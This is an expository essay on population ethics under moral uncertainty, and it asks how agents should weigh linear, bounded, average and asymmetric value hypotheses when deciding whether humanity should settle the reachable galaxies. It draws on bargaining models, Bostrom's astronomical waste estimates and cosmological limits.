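Splitting resources can also waste them. In a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, the view that creating people is gravely wrong even if they would be happy. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or bed nets that protect children from malaria. If she gives half her money to the fertility programme and half to contraception, the effects cancel out, although bed nets would do some good according to both theories.

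They therefore propose Moral Marketplace Theory. The agent imagines that each theory has a representative, who owns a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory. Representatives may make any deal that leaves each party better off by the standards of their own theory. If they find no such deal, each spends their share as they like, which is Proportionality.

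To choose among possible deals, the agent uses a rule from the mathematician John Nash. It picks the deal that maximises the product of the representatives' gains over what they would have without one. Let $f$, $c$ and $m$ be the fractions of Jane's money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. In the authors' example, the values on the two theories are $10f - 10c + 3m$ and $-10f + 10c + 3m$. An even split between fertility and contraception scores 0 on both, so the agent must maximise

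$$(10f - 10c + 3m)(-10f + 10c + 3m) = 9m^2 - 100(f-c)^2$$

The best choice is to give everything to malaria, which scores 3 on each theory. Multiplying all the values on one theory by ten multiplies the product for every option by ten, so the best choice stays the same. High stakes therefore give a theory's representative no extra power, and the agent needs no exchange rate between the theories.

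Some choices can't be divided. The authors discuss a case in which an agent can push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and has 10% credence in a theory on which it should. They consider giving each representative a chance of deciding what the agent does, equal to the agent's credence in that representative's theory, so the agent would push the man with a probability of 10%. They disagree about whether this is acceptable, so they also offer a version in which the agent takes the action most likely to win the lottery after the representatives have made any deals.

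Neither version works well for extinction. Without a deal, the agent with 51% credence in the person-affecting view and 49% in the Total View would choose the risky option with a probability of 51% in the lottery version and with certainty in the other.

### When one share spoils another

Dividing the galaxies requires little sacrifice only if the representative of the bounded hypothesis doesn't care what happens outside the Milky Way. An anti-natalist with a galaxy to herself would still regard billions of other galaxies full of happy people as a catastrophe, so no division by territory could satisfy both her and a total utilitarian.

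The same trouble arises for a hypothesis that puts a ceiling on how good outcomes can be but no floor on how bad. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) includes an argument that badness has no lower limit, since a future with ten times as many beings in torment seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly $10^{22}$ accessible star systems, so if one excellent solar system comes close to the ceiling, using every system for the worst purpose would be more than $10^{22}$ times as bad as the best future is good. On such a view, being guaranteed the Milky Way is worth little if there is even a small chance that others will fill distant galaxies with suffering. The hypothesis's representative would want a ban on creating suffering anywhere, and a total utilitarian could accept the ban and lose little if the best uses of resources involve no suffering.

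Representatives may also want the same place. Many religious people care about particular sites on Earth, and nothing in another galaxy could replace the Temple Mount in Jerusalem for either of the religions that claim it. Expansion must also start from Earth, so a total utilitarian needs some of the nearby resources early, when they are most valuable on a person-affecting hypothesis. On a linear hypothesis, value keeps growing with the number of galaxies, so if two such hypotheses disagree about the best use of resources, dividing the galaxies gives each only a share of the value it would get from all of them.

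### Compromise between groups

If different people hold the hypotheses, instead of one uncertain agent, those people can actually trade. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued that agents with different values may expect to do better by compromising than in a winner-takes-all fight. Suppose two groups each have an even chance of winning all the galaxies. For a group whose values are linear in resources, a peaceful equal split is worth the same as fighting, apart from whatever the fight would destroy. For a group with bounded values, half the galaxies would provide almost everything it wants, so an equal split is worth nearly twice as much as fighting.

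Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe such a compromise in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). In their example, most of society holds common-sense values and a small group accepts total utilitarianism. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, the minority settles every other accessible galaxy, and each group gets a future close to the best it can imagine. They think the most likely route to a great future is for some people to find and care about the right values and trade with everyone else.

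Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* argues that threats could undo this. Someone who knows what others most hate can demand their resources by threatening to create it. If some people carry out their threats, the future could be worse than nothing. Trade could also become impossible if a few people gained most of the power, or if a majority banned the things a minority values most.

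In its 2026 essay, Forethought considers what happens if groups divide space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. On a linear hypothesis, a group that controls 10% of resources and uses them in the best way achieves about 10% of the possible value, plus whatever the others add. Slightly increasing the influence of groups with better values before settlement would then slightly improve the future. On a bounded hypothesis, a small territory might be enough, provided the other groups don't produce anything bad.

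Individuals may divide their resources in a similar way. Forethought considers the idea that spending on people's self-interested wants has diminishing returns, while spending on their moral wants has constant returns. Suppose someone's utility is $100\ln x + y$, where $x$ is spending on herself and $y$ is spending on moral goals. Once she has more than 100 units, she spends 100 on herself and the rest on moral goals, which is 90% of a budget of 1,000 and 99.99% of a budget of a million. Forethought replies that this does not show that very rich people in the future would use nearly everything for good ends, because wants with constant returns need not be moral, or correct. Some people might want to live as long as possible, collect stars as others collect stamps, or build endless temples to their god.

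*Stratified Utopia*, an essay on LessWrong, applies the division between near and distant resources to the whole future. It distinguishes mundane values, such as friendship, parties and raising children, from exotic ones, such as maximising total well-being. Mundane values need only limited resources, mostly nearby and soon, whereas exotic values always benefit from more resources, whether near or far. The essay therefore pictures space divided into layers around Earth. The innermost would resemble the present world without its worst injustices, layers further out would contain people with very long lives or mechanical bodies, and the outermost would hold whatever best serves the exotic values.

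An example in the essay uses Nash's rule. On the mundane values, all the nearby resources are worth 100 and all the distant ones 1. On the exotic values, these numbers are reversed. Splitting both kinds of resources equally would give each side 50.5. Nash's rule instead gives all the nearby resources to the mundane side and all the distant ones to the exotic side, so each side gets 100. The author expects markets, and even war, to lead to a similar result, because whoever values something most will pay the most or fight hardest for it.

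Even so, the author gives this future only about a 5% chance. That is the product of four rough estimates:

- 75% that resources go to those who value them most
- 50% that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence
- 45% that the two still want different resources when the division happens
- 30% that the division lasts

Mundane values might become exotic as people reflect on them or compete for status, and powerful AI systems with strange linear goals might compete for the distant galaxies. A reader objected that war would probably leave one winner, and that some people's ideals are intolerable to others. For example, someone who sees wild nature as immense suffering and someone who sees a world managed by AI as torture can't both be content with what happens on Earth. The author replied that people who worry most about suffering in nature usually care more about the distant galaxies,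 where far more is at stake. They could therefore make a deal, but they would have to accept suffering on Earth in return.

### Trading influence between possible universes

Representatives can do even better by trading across several decisions. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case from Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt in which Jenny must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing matters much more. Suppose each theory gives 10 points for the right choice on the issue that matters more to it and 1 point for the right choice on the other issue. Deciding each issue by a coin toss gives each theory 5.5 points on average. If each representative gives way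 on the issue that matters less to its theory, Jenny refuses to kill and funds extinction prevention, and each theory gets 10 points.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see it as a problem that the answer depends on how many decisions the agent considers together. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the agent should consider all the plans it can decide on at that moment. A much wider bargain would include decisions in universes that turn out not to exist.

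Wei Dai proposed such a bargain on LessWrong in 2014. It concerns what Nick Bostrom calls astronomical waste, which LessWrong's *Astronomical Waste* page defines as the opportunities lost by not colonising the universe. The argument starts from a time when people thought the universe might support unlimited computation. The best guess now is that life and computation will end after about $10^{120}$ operations.

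Suppose Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, who cares mainly about her own near future, make a bet before anyone knows this. They think it equally likely that the universe allows $10^{120}$ operations or an inconceivably larger number. If the universe is small, Tom will give Eve his million dollars, and if it is large, Eve will give Tom 100,000 dollars. Eve expects to gain 450,000 dollars. Tom also expects to gain by his own values, as long as a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the large universe as in the small one, and he thinks it does vastly more.

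An agent uncertain between linear and bounded values could have made the same deal within itself. Wei Dai used a model from Bostrom and Toby Ord, in which each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. The total-utilitarian delegates would have given up votes in small universes for more votes in large ones. Since our universe now appears to be one of the small ones, they have no votes left here. The agent should therefore care little about the galaxies it could reach, even if it still has considerable credence in total utilitarianism.

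How much the linear side must give up depends on how the delegates bargain. Suppose it starts with 40% of the influence in both universes, the small universe has a probability of 99%, and the large one has a million times the resources. The bounded side cares equally about its share of influence in each universe. Because the large universe is so unlikely, the bounded side would trade its 60 percentage points of influence there for about 0.6 points in the small one. If the linear side gave up only that much, it would keep 39.4% of the influence in the small universe. Under Nash's rule, it would give up all 40%, because that loss is negligible compared with its gain in the large universe.

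The people who discussed the post raised several objections:

- **The agent may not have made the deal.** Wei Dai asked whether someone should act as if their delegates had made a deal that they never made. One reason to do so comes from updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in. Wei Dai granted that this conclusion is counterintuitive, that the theory may be wrong, and that nobody knows how to apply its mathematics to human beings.
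- **The parliament may be the wrong model.** Wei Dai became more sceptical of it too, but answered that delegates who can't trade may leave the agent with an option that every theory ranks no higher than some alternative, and some rank lower.
- **The parliament has a problem with time.** If it decides only the next action, it misses trades between earlier and later decisions. If it settles every future decision at once, it becomes very hard to use, and it is unclear how it should respond when the agent learns more about ethics.
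- **The agent may be unable to keep its side.** In a large universe, a person might be incapable of working much harder for the distant future, so the linear side would never receive its payment.
- **The agent may not need a deal.** A philanthropist who learns that the universe is smaller than she thought could simply spend less on the distant future, because it now offers less value.

The last objection explains a smaller change than Wei Dai's, because with 20 billion galaxies within reach, the linear stakes remain enormous and could still determine her choice under the expected-value rule. Only the deal would require the linear side to give up nearly everything.

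The bargain also shares a weakness with a scale that an agent fixes before it knows the size of the universe. Both depend on the agent's starting probabilities and break down if the agent assigns any probability to infinite resources. Wei Dai returned to the subject in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), accepted that a total utilitarian may reject the argument for various reasons, and looked instead for ways that people in this universe might affect larger ones.

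## How much is within reach, and whether value keeps growing with it

In Wei Dai's bargain, a universe that allows $10^{120}$ operations counts as small. For a total utilitarian on Earth it is still enormous, and the credence at which a linear hypothesis starts to decide an agent's choices depends on its size and on the rival hypotheses. Some views that seem to limit value rank options almost as a linear hypothesis does, once we count everything else the universe may contain.

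### How many lives the resources could support

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives people forgo by delaying the settlement of space. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed it has $10^{13}$ stars. He made one estimate for biological people and another for people simulated on computers.

| | Biological people | Simulated people |
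|---|---|---|
| Supported by each star | $10^{10}$ | $10^{25}$ |
| Alive at once in the supercluster | $10^{23}$ | $10^{38}$ |
| Lives forgone per second of delay | More than $10^{13}$ | About $10^{29}$ |

Bostrom bases his figure for simulated people on the assumptions that a planet-sized structure could use a star's energy to perform $10^{42}$ operations per second and that simulating a human brain takes at most $10^{17}$. Engineers have outlined such structures, but nobody can build one. He also assumes that simulating people's surroundings would take little extra computation and that their lives would be worth living. He mentions a larger estimate of $10^{46}$ lives per century but sets it aside because no known technology could come close to using all the energy included in it.

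The two columns differ by a factor of $10^{15}$, so the amount of value within reach depends heavily on whether simulated people have well-being. But under the expected-value rule, an agent that gave simulated people only a 1% chance of having well-being would still count them as equivalent to $10^{36}$ people, ten trillion times the biological figure.

Bostrom's rates measure the loss from delay. For the total at stake, Tarsney and Thomas quote his 2013 estimate that a civilisation that settles the stars could support at least $10^{32}$ human lives of a century each, or $10^{52}$ simulated ones. Greaves and Ord assumed only 70 trillion future lives when they estimated that an agent needs about 1% credence in the Total View before making a small sacrifice to reduce the risk of extinction. For the same sacrifice and reduction in risk, $10^{32}$ lives would lower the required credence to about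 7 in $10^{21}$, and $10^{52}$ lives to about 7 in $10^{41}$.

These totals matter on many views besides total utilitarianism. Bostrom points out that value could lie in friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty as well as in happiness. The loss is still astronomical as long as a good life doesn't count for less because many others have good lives too or because it comes later. He adds that this only has to be true of a significant part of value. For example, if diversity added less and less as the population grew but well-being kept adding up, the well-being alone would make the loss enormous.

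Bostrom also gives a reason to doubt that person-affecting hypotheses are bounded. If nobody alive today will ever use the resources of space, the six billion people then alive would each lose about 40 years of life to extinction, or 240 billion years in total. But progress against ageing might let some of them live long enough to benefit from settlement, and he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%. If everyone alive had a 1% chance of a billion additional years, the expected gain would be 60 quadrillion years, 250,000 times as much. Present people would then stand to benefit from settlement, unlike the generation in Greaves and Ord's estimate, which only pays for it.

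How fast this stake grows depends on whether people can keep turning resources into well-being. Bostrom notes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with much less money. Bostrom thinks extra years and greater mental powers might not lose their value the way extra money does, but leaves the question open.

### The galaxies that ships could reach

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so light or a spacecraft leaving Earth now would never reach many of the galaxies astronomers can see. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) puts the boundary of the reachable region at 14.5 billion light-years, while the observable universe extends about 46.5 billion light-years in every direction. The reachable region is therefore about 3% of the observable volume, and its share is shrinking.

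Tarsney and Thomas say about 20 billion of the 400 billion observable galaxies, or 5%, are reachable, and cite Toby Ord for both figures. Forethought also uses 20 billion reachable galaxies, and $10^{22}$ reachable stars. The star count may be a few times too high. In *A Map of the Universe* (2005), J. Richard Gott and colleagues estimated that the whole observable universe has about $6 \times 10^{22}$ stars, and 3% to 5% of that is only about $2$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$. This error would be small compared with the uncertainty about how many people each star could support.

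Forethought considers the settlement of other star systems feasible and even likely, citing *Eternity in Six Hours*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg on how intelligent life could spread between galaxies. Forethought adds that settlement could begin within years or decades if advances in AI lead to explosive industrial growth.

Greaves and Ord's estimate for settlement stops at the Milky Way. They assumed 100,000 settled planets and found a gain 100 million times as large as the sacrifice. If people settled every reachable galaxy to the same extent, for the same initial sacrifice, simple multiplication gives a ratio of

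$$20 \text{ billion} \times 100 \text{ million} = 2 \times 10^{18}$$

The credence needed in the Total View would fall from 1 in 100 million to about 5 in $10^{19}$.

This calculation keeps all of Greaves and Ord's assumptions and adds some bold ones. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is more than 2 million light-years away, so even the fastest ships would have to keep working for more than 2 million years, over ten times as long as Greaves and Ord expect a settlement to last (200,000 years). Other civilisations may also have taken some of the galaxies. Bostrom notes that the larger the region, the less certain we can be that nobody else will have colonised parts of it before we arrive. If half the galaxies were taken, the gain would halve.

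The expected-value rule is not very sensitive to such doubts. Suppose the sacrifice were certain to settle the Milky Way but had only a one in a billion chance of also leading to the settlement of all the other galaxies. That chance would raise the ratio from 100 million to 2.1 billion, so the agent would need a credence of about 1 in 2 billion.

### Physical limits and what could lift them

Sandberg and Manheim argue that, if current physics is roughly right, the value at stake in any decision is finite. They note that at 2% annual growth, the world economy would be $10^{860}$ times its present size after 100,000 years, but in that time people could not get beyond the Milky Way and its smaller neighbours. Even if they turned the galaxy's entire mass into $4 \times 10^{40}$ human beings, who each produced a million dollars of value a year for all of that time, the annual return on everything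 humanity could invest today would be only 0.08%. The volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, so no steady percentage rate of growth can last.

Over longer periods, the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much matter is within reach. Time is limited too, since on current theories protons eventually decay and even black holes evaporate. A region of a given size and energy can also store only a finite amount of information, and Sandberg and Manheim put the limit for the reachable universe at $8.3 \times 10^{121}$ bits. The number of possible arrangements is therefore finite, so the best can be only finitely many steps better than the worst.

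Sandberg and Manheim extend this to views on which one good is infinitely better than another. Suppose any amount of good A outweighs every amount of good B, and any amount of B outweighs every amount of C. If the universe can hold at most $M$ units of each, giving C a value of 1, B a value of $M+1$ and A a value of $(M+1)^2$ ranks every bundle of goods in the same order. (They use $M^2+1$ for A, which is slightly too low, since $M$ units of B and $M$ of C together come to $M^2+2M$.) Using finite values hardly weakens such a hypothesis in a mixture, because $M$ may be astronomically large.

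Under a linear hypothesis, value rises in proportion to $R$, the resources within reach, up to any finite limit on $R$. Such a limit therefore doesn't make the hypothesis bounded in the relevant sense.

Several discoveries could raise the cap or remove it. The reachable region is finite because of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. The distance a ship could travel stays finite if $w$, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, remains below $-1/3$. Sandberg and Manheim use a 2013 review's value of $-0.98 \pm 0.06$, which is far below that threshold, but they acknowledge that $w$ might change over time and that astronomers may be unable to tell. Faster-than-light travel would also remove the limit on distance, though it would create time-travel paradoxes.

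Removing the limit on distance would not be enough, because structures would also have to last forever. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilisation could hibernate for longer and longer periods and so compute forever on finite energy. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman concluded that this fails in a universe dominated by a cosmological constant, the simplest form of dark energy, and that eternal material life is implausible in any universe. Sandberg and Manheim infer that several independent parts of physics would have to be wrong at once, which they consider improbable.

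But they concede that any probability of being wrong makes the expected value infinite. To limit this problem, they propose that an agent ignore any outcome so improbable that no possible evidence could convince it the outcome had happened. The strongest evidence the visible universe could supply would give odds of about $e^{10^{123}}$ to 1, so this rule would exclude almost nothing. It would not exclude the possibility that physicists have misunderstood dark energy, which is vastly more probable than that. An agent that maximizes expected value therefore gets a finite limit only if it treats current physics as certain.

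### Average views in a crowded universe

Even with finite resources, the linear hypothesis faces less opposition if its rivals also assign more value to more people. Tarsney and Thomas showed that the Average View comes to agree with a critical-level hypothesis when a large enough background population lies outside the agent's influence, and their theorem gives a sufficient size for that population.

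Let $c$ be the average well-being of the background population $Z$, and let $V_c(X)$ be the value of population $X$ on a critical-level hypothesis with its level at $c$. If $V_c(X)$ is greater than $V_c(Y)$, the Average View also ranks $X$ higher whenever

$$|Z| > \frac{|X|\,V_c(Y) - |Y|\,V_c(X)}{V_c(X) - V_c(Y)}$$

Their example compares raising ten billion people from a well-being of 1 to 2 with leaving them at 1 and creating 100 billion new people at 1.5. With a background average of zero, the larger population has a critical-level value of 160 billion and the smaller one 20 billion. The formula gives a threshold of about 4.3 billion background lives, which is fewer than the number of people alive today. Above that threshold, the Average View favours creating the new people.

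A change in ranking is weaker than linear growth, however. If an agent adds $N$ people with a well-being of $w$, the average rises by

$$(w-c)\,\frac{N}{N+|Z|}$$

This curve has the same shape as the one for the bounded hypothesis on which one planet achieves half of the ceiling, with half of the possible gain coming when the added population equals the background population. Value grows almost in proportion to the added population up to roughly a tenth of the background population. When the added population is far larger than the background population, new people add almost nothing.

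Whether the Average View is linear in practice therefore depends on how large the background population is compared with the number of people a civilisation could create. Tarsney and Thomas also estimate that at least $5 \times 10^{20}$ vertebrates have lived over the last 500 million years. This is thousands of times the $10^{17}$ people who could live if the population stayed at its present size until the Earth became uninhabitable, but a tiny fraction of the $10^{32}$ who could live among the stars.

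*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) gets a larger background population by looking beyond the reachable galaxies. It reports a calculation that, with 99% confidence, the whole universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part. Since the observable part has about 20 times as many galaxies as the reachable part, the whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the reachable part. If life arises in many places, at least 99% of it should be permanently beyond our influence. If other civilisations fill the rest of the universe as densely as ours could fill its own region, then on the Average View the last person our civilisation created would add 98.7% as much value as the first.

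Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this claim than in their count of past animals, since nobody has found life elsewhere. The geometry of the universe is also uncertain. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* notes that in a "small universe" observers could already see everything there is, so there would be no unseen galaxies that might contain other civilisations.

They also state a condition that weakens the practical result. Two views that agree about the sizes of all differences in value will agree about gambles if there is *certain* to be a large enough background population. An agent unsure about aliens doesn't meet this condition. Suppose it is 99% sure that the background population is $10^{40}$ and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is only the $5 \times 10^{20}$ vertebrates in Earth's past. If its civilisation adds $10^{32}$ people, the average rises by a hundred-millionth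 of the gap $w-c$ in the first case and by almost the whole gap in the second. The second case therefore contributes about a million times as much to the expected increase, despite its lower probability.

On the Average View, such an agent should therefore choose almost as if Earth had the only life in the universe, assuming the background average is similar in both cases. The value of adding people would level off after about $10^{22}$ of them, long before the resources ran out.

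Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for views concerned with inequality, some of which subtract a penalty for inequality from total or average well-being. When the background population is large, these views rank options by adding up a separate value for each person, usually with extra weight for the badly off. The value of adding people then grows in proportion to their number, as on a linear hypothesis.

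One view that Tarsney and Thomas examine is an exception. It ranks everyone from worst off to best off and gives each person a smaller weight than the one before, by a fixed factor. Suppose the factor is one half and the background consists of 100 people with a well-being of 100. Adding someone with a well-being of 99 puts that person at the bottom and halves the weight of everyone else, which lowers the total by about 0.5. No number of added people with a well-being of 1,000 could make up for this, because they come last in the order and their combined weight is close to zero. Tarsney and Thomas call this result the Snobbish Conclusion and think it seems crazy.

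The other views also lose some appeal. Many people like the Average View because it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But if there is a large background population whose average well-being is zero, the Average View implies that adding slightly more than a trillion people with a well-being of 1 is better than adding ten billion with a well-being of 100. If that population's average is 50, adding 1,600 people with a well-being of 10 is worse than adding 1,000 people with a well-being of −10, whose lives are not worth living. Tarsney and Thomas find such implications nearly as counterintuitive as the Repugnant Conclusion.

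### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

Forethought makes a parallel argument about views that directly cap value. The most natural such view caps how good the universe as a whole can be. If there are many other civilisations, ours can change the total only slightly, so value would be roughly linear in what we add, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range.

Suppose, for example, that $x$ is the amount of good in the universe, measured in civilisations like the best that ours could become, and that its value is

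$$B\,\frac{x}{x+100}$$

If there are already 1,000 such civilisations elsewhere, ours can move $x$ only from 1,000 to 1,001. The second half of that increase adds 99.9% as much value as the first half. Someone who accepts this view would therefore rank options for our civilisation almost exactly as someone with a linear hypothesis would, even though the value of the universe cannot exceed $B$.

If most of an agent's credence is in views of this kind, expansion can score highest without an improbable hypothesis dominating the others, because nearly all the agent's hypotheses favour it. But the amounts of value are small. In the example, our whole civilisation adds less than a ten-thousandth of $B$, so such a view has little influence either way if the agent keeps the scale fixed.

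The usual motive for accepting a ceiling on value is that many people would choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia within the solar system over a 0.001% chance of the best possible future with extinction otherwise. On a linear hypothesis, the gamble has the higher value. Forethought thinks a ceiling on the value of the whole universe doesn't solve this problem, because the gamble still has the higher value if the universe is crowded enough.

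### A ceiling on what one civilisation can add

The exception is a view on which the ceiling applies to the difference our own civilisation makes, whatever happens elsewhere. If that ceiling is low enough for people to get close to it with the resources within reach, value levels off, and the guaranteed utopia can be better than the gamble. The bounded hypotheses in the examples with planets and galaxies are of this kind. Forethought raises several objections to them.

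One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some. (This is a different sense of "dominate" from one hypothesis dominating a mixture.) Suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 100 units of value, with equal probability, and our civilisation's contribution can count for at most 15 units.

| Option | What we add if the rest is worth 0 | What we add if the rest is worth 100 | Possible totals | Score with the ceiling |
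|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 or 110 | 10 |
| Uneven | 110 | 0 | 110 or 100 | 7.5 |

Each option has a 50% chance of producing a total of 110. The other 50% of the time, the uneven option gives 100 and the steady one only 10, so anyone who cares how good the universe is should choose the uneven one. But the steady option scores higher under the ceiling on our own contribution.

A view that puts a ceiling on value could combine good and bad by subtracting the bad from the good and applying the ceiling to what is left. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering were exactly balanced by galaxies of flourishing, so that the whole was no better than extinction. If one solar system containing a common-sense utopia were added, the net good would be the same as if only that utopia existed, so the whole future would count as close to the best possible. Forethought finds it strange that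 such a small change could matter so much.

The alternative is to apply one curve to the good things and another to the bad things, then add the results. Suppose a single flourishing solar system achieves more than half the possible good, and bad things count in the same way. If a civilisation spreads to all $10^{22}$ stars and one part in $10^{22}$ of what it creates is bad, the bad parts add up to one solar system, and the future loses more than half of its possible value. In a world with $400 trillion of wealth, the equivalent would be spending a few millionths of a cent on something bad. On this view, a civilisation can easily create enough good to get close to the ceiling, but its future can be great only if it contains practically no suffering.

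Forethought concludes that a great future is easy to reach only on views that put a low upper limit on our civilisation's net contribution to value, and that these views are a narrow and not very plausible part of the range. It adds that such a view may favour extinction if there is no limit, or only a very distant one, to how bad the future can be, because a small chance of a terrible future would then outweigh a much larger chance of a wonderful one.

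Defenders of the view have good replies to some of these objections. The stochastic dominance objection assumes that the value of the whole universe is what counts, which they deny. If we count only what our civilisation adds, the uneven option does not stochastically dominate the steady one, because it has a 50% chance of adding nothing. Sandberg and Manheim give this way of counting some support. They argue that the value of a decision depends only on its effects, so inaccessible parts of the universe are irrelevant to it. But they are defending the claim that differences in value are finite, which doesn't require a ceiling on those differences. Tarsney and Thomas's objection to ignoring the rest of the world still applies, since the view can favour an act that makes the world as a whole worse.

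Total utilitarianism also shares part of the oddity about scales. It implies that enough flourishing can exactly cancel a million galaxies of suffering, and that one more utopia then makes the total positive. The view with a ceiling is peculiar in that the last solar system accounts for most of the possible value.

The defender could also return to a ceiling on the whole universe and rely on uncertainty about aliens, as with the Average View. Suppose the value of the universe is $x/(x+1)$ times the ceiling, where $x$ is the number of flourishing solar systems. If there is no other life, our first such system achieves half of the ceiling. If others have already filled $10^{22}$ systems, filling another $10^{22}$ would add only about 5 parts in $10^{23}$. The agent's choices therefore depend almost entirely on the possibility that we are alone, unless its probability is below about 1 in $10^{22}$,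 and nobody has evidence that strong for the existence of aliens. The agent would treat value as levelling off after a few solar systems, which fits the intuition about common-sense utopia, without violating stochastic dominance. This answers the argument from a crowded universe for anyone with a low enough ceiling, though the problems with combining good and bad remain.

A linear hypothesis can still dominate if the agent keeps the scale fixed. If the bounded view has a low ceiling on value, its stakes stay limited while those of the linear hypothesis grow with the number of reachable galaxies. If the ceiling is high, the bounded view is nearly linear and ranks expansion much as the linear hypothesis does.

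The required credence can be much higher if goodness has a ceiling but badness has no floor, as Forethought considers plausible. Suppose people settle $10^{22}$ solar systems and one in a million turns out as bad as the others are good. On the linear hypothesis, the gain is about $10^{22}$ units. On the view with a ceiling and no floor, the good systems together add at most about one unit, while the bad ones subtract $10^{16}$. If the two views agree about how bad each bad system is, the agent needs a credence of about 1 in a million in the linear hypothesis to expand, compared with about 5 in $10^{19}$ in the calculation for all reachable galaxies. Doubling the number of stars would double both the gain and the loss, so the required credence would fall only if people could make the bad systems rarer.

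## Whether the hypotheses that win agree on expansion

Even if an agent keeps its scale fixed, vast resources are within reach, and linear hypotheses determine how its mixture ranks the options, we still don't know what the agent will do. The amount at stake grows with resources on every linear hypothesis, but an extra populated planet can be a gain on one and a loss on another.

### How critical levels merge

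Critical-level hypotheses all agree about the value of making an existing person better off, so an agent can treat a unit of well-being as worth the same on each. Credences in several of them then act like a credence in just one, as in the earlier case of the levels 0 and 20. Greaves and Ord leave out the proof, which is short. Let $c_i$ be the agent's credence in the hypothesis with critical level $\alpha_i$, and let $C$ be the sum of these credences. Collecting the terms for each person gives

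$$\sum_i c_i \sum_j (w_j-\alpha_i) = C\sum_j (w_j-\bar\alpha), \qquad \bar\alpha = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i}{C}$$

so the merged level $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the separate levels, weighted by credence. With 40% credence in the Total View, whose level is zero, and 10% in a hypothesis with level $\alpha$, this becomes

$$0.4\sum_j w_j + 0.1\sum_j (w_j-\alpha) = 0.5\sum_j\left(w_j-\frac{\alpha}{5}\right)$$

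Adding $N$ people with an average well-being of $w$ therefore changes the mixture by $C\,N\,(w-\bar\alpha)$, apart from what the agent's other hypotheses contribute. The merged hypothesis assigns negative value to adding people when their average well-being is below $\bar\alpha$. This threshold doesn't depend on $C$ or $N$, so more planets make the gain or loss larger without changing its sign.

In their settlement estimate, Greaves and Ord assumed that the settlers' quality of life would be half as good as on Earth, so if people on Earth have a well-being of 50, the settlers have 25. An agent that splits its credence 40 to 10 between the Total View and a level of $\alpha$ would oppose settlement only if $\alpha$ were above 125, two and a half times the well-being on Earth. An agent that splits its credence equally between the Total View and a level of 60 has a merged level of 30 and would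 oppose settlement. Greaves and Ord think it reasonable to expect that future people will be above the average of the plausible levels. They accept that mediocre lives, or a lot of credence in very high levels, would reverse the result, and the aversion to a large population would then outweigh every hypothesis in favour of settling.

Forethought notes that a future of happy but very short-lived beings might also have negative value on a critical-level hypothesis, because each being may have too little lifetime well-being to reach the critical level.

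Some credence in the Average View can be included in the merger, since Tarsney and Thomas showed that this view behaves like a critical-level hypothesis when the background population is large. Its weight depends on how the agent compares average with total well-being. Suppose an agent has 40% credence in each of the Total and Average Views, and the background population is $10^{13}$ with an average well-being of 30. If a point of average well-being is worth one point of total well-being, the Average View's weight shrinks by a factor of $10^{13}$ and the merged critical level stays practically zero. If a point of average well-being is instead worth $10^{13}$ points of total well-being, the level rises to 15, as long as the added population is much smaller than the background.

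### Hypotheses on which expansion is a loss

Greaves and Ord doubted that any serious rival could oppose the Total View by an amount that grows without limit. Rozendal (2019) argues in a philosophy master's thesis, *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, that asymmetric views do so. On these familiar views, creating an unhappy person is worse than creating an equally happy person is good.

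The intuition behind them comes from cases like Rozendal's Susan. She has a mostly pleasant life, but a psychopath kidnaps and tortures her for weeks. Someone who knew all this in advance might think it better not to create her. The intuition gets stronger if the choice is whether to create twenty people, nineteen of whom are happy and one of whom suffers immensely for a whole lifetime.

Let $G$ be the total well-being in happy lives and $S$ the total suffering in unhappy ones. Rozendal's asymmetric views value a future at

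$$N G - S$$

where $N$ is the weight of a happy life relative to an equally unhappy one. On the Total View $N=1$. On a moderate asymmetric view it might be 1/10, and on a strict one it is 0, so that no amount of happiness makes up for any suffering. A future is better than extinction on such a view only if $G/S$ is above $1/N$. With credence in the Total View and in the view with a weight of 1/10, the agent's hypotheses therefore disagree about every future with between one and ten times as much happiness as suffering.

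Three of Rozendal's futures show the range. Each has about $10^{21}$ lives, and a very good or very bad life counts for 1,000 units. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

| Future | Total View | Asymmetric view, if both views agree about bad lives | Asymmetric view, if both agree about good lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utopia: almost no suffering | $10^{24}$ | $10^{23}$ | $10^{24}$ |
| "Decent & Big": twice as much happiness as suffering | $5\times10^{23}$ | $-4\times10^{23}$ | $-4\times10^{24}$ |
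| Dystopia: almost no happiness | $-10^{24}$ | $-10^{24}$ | $-10^{25}$ |

Take the middle future, with the scales matched so that both views agree about bad lives. Let $p$ be the agent's credence in the Total View and $1-p$ its credence in the asymmetric view. The mixture values this future at

$$5\times10^{23}\,p - 4\times10^{23}\,(1-p)$$

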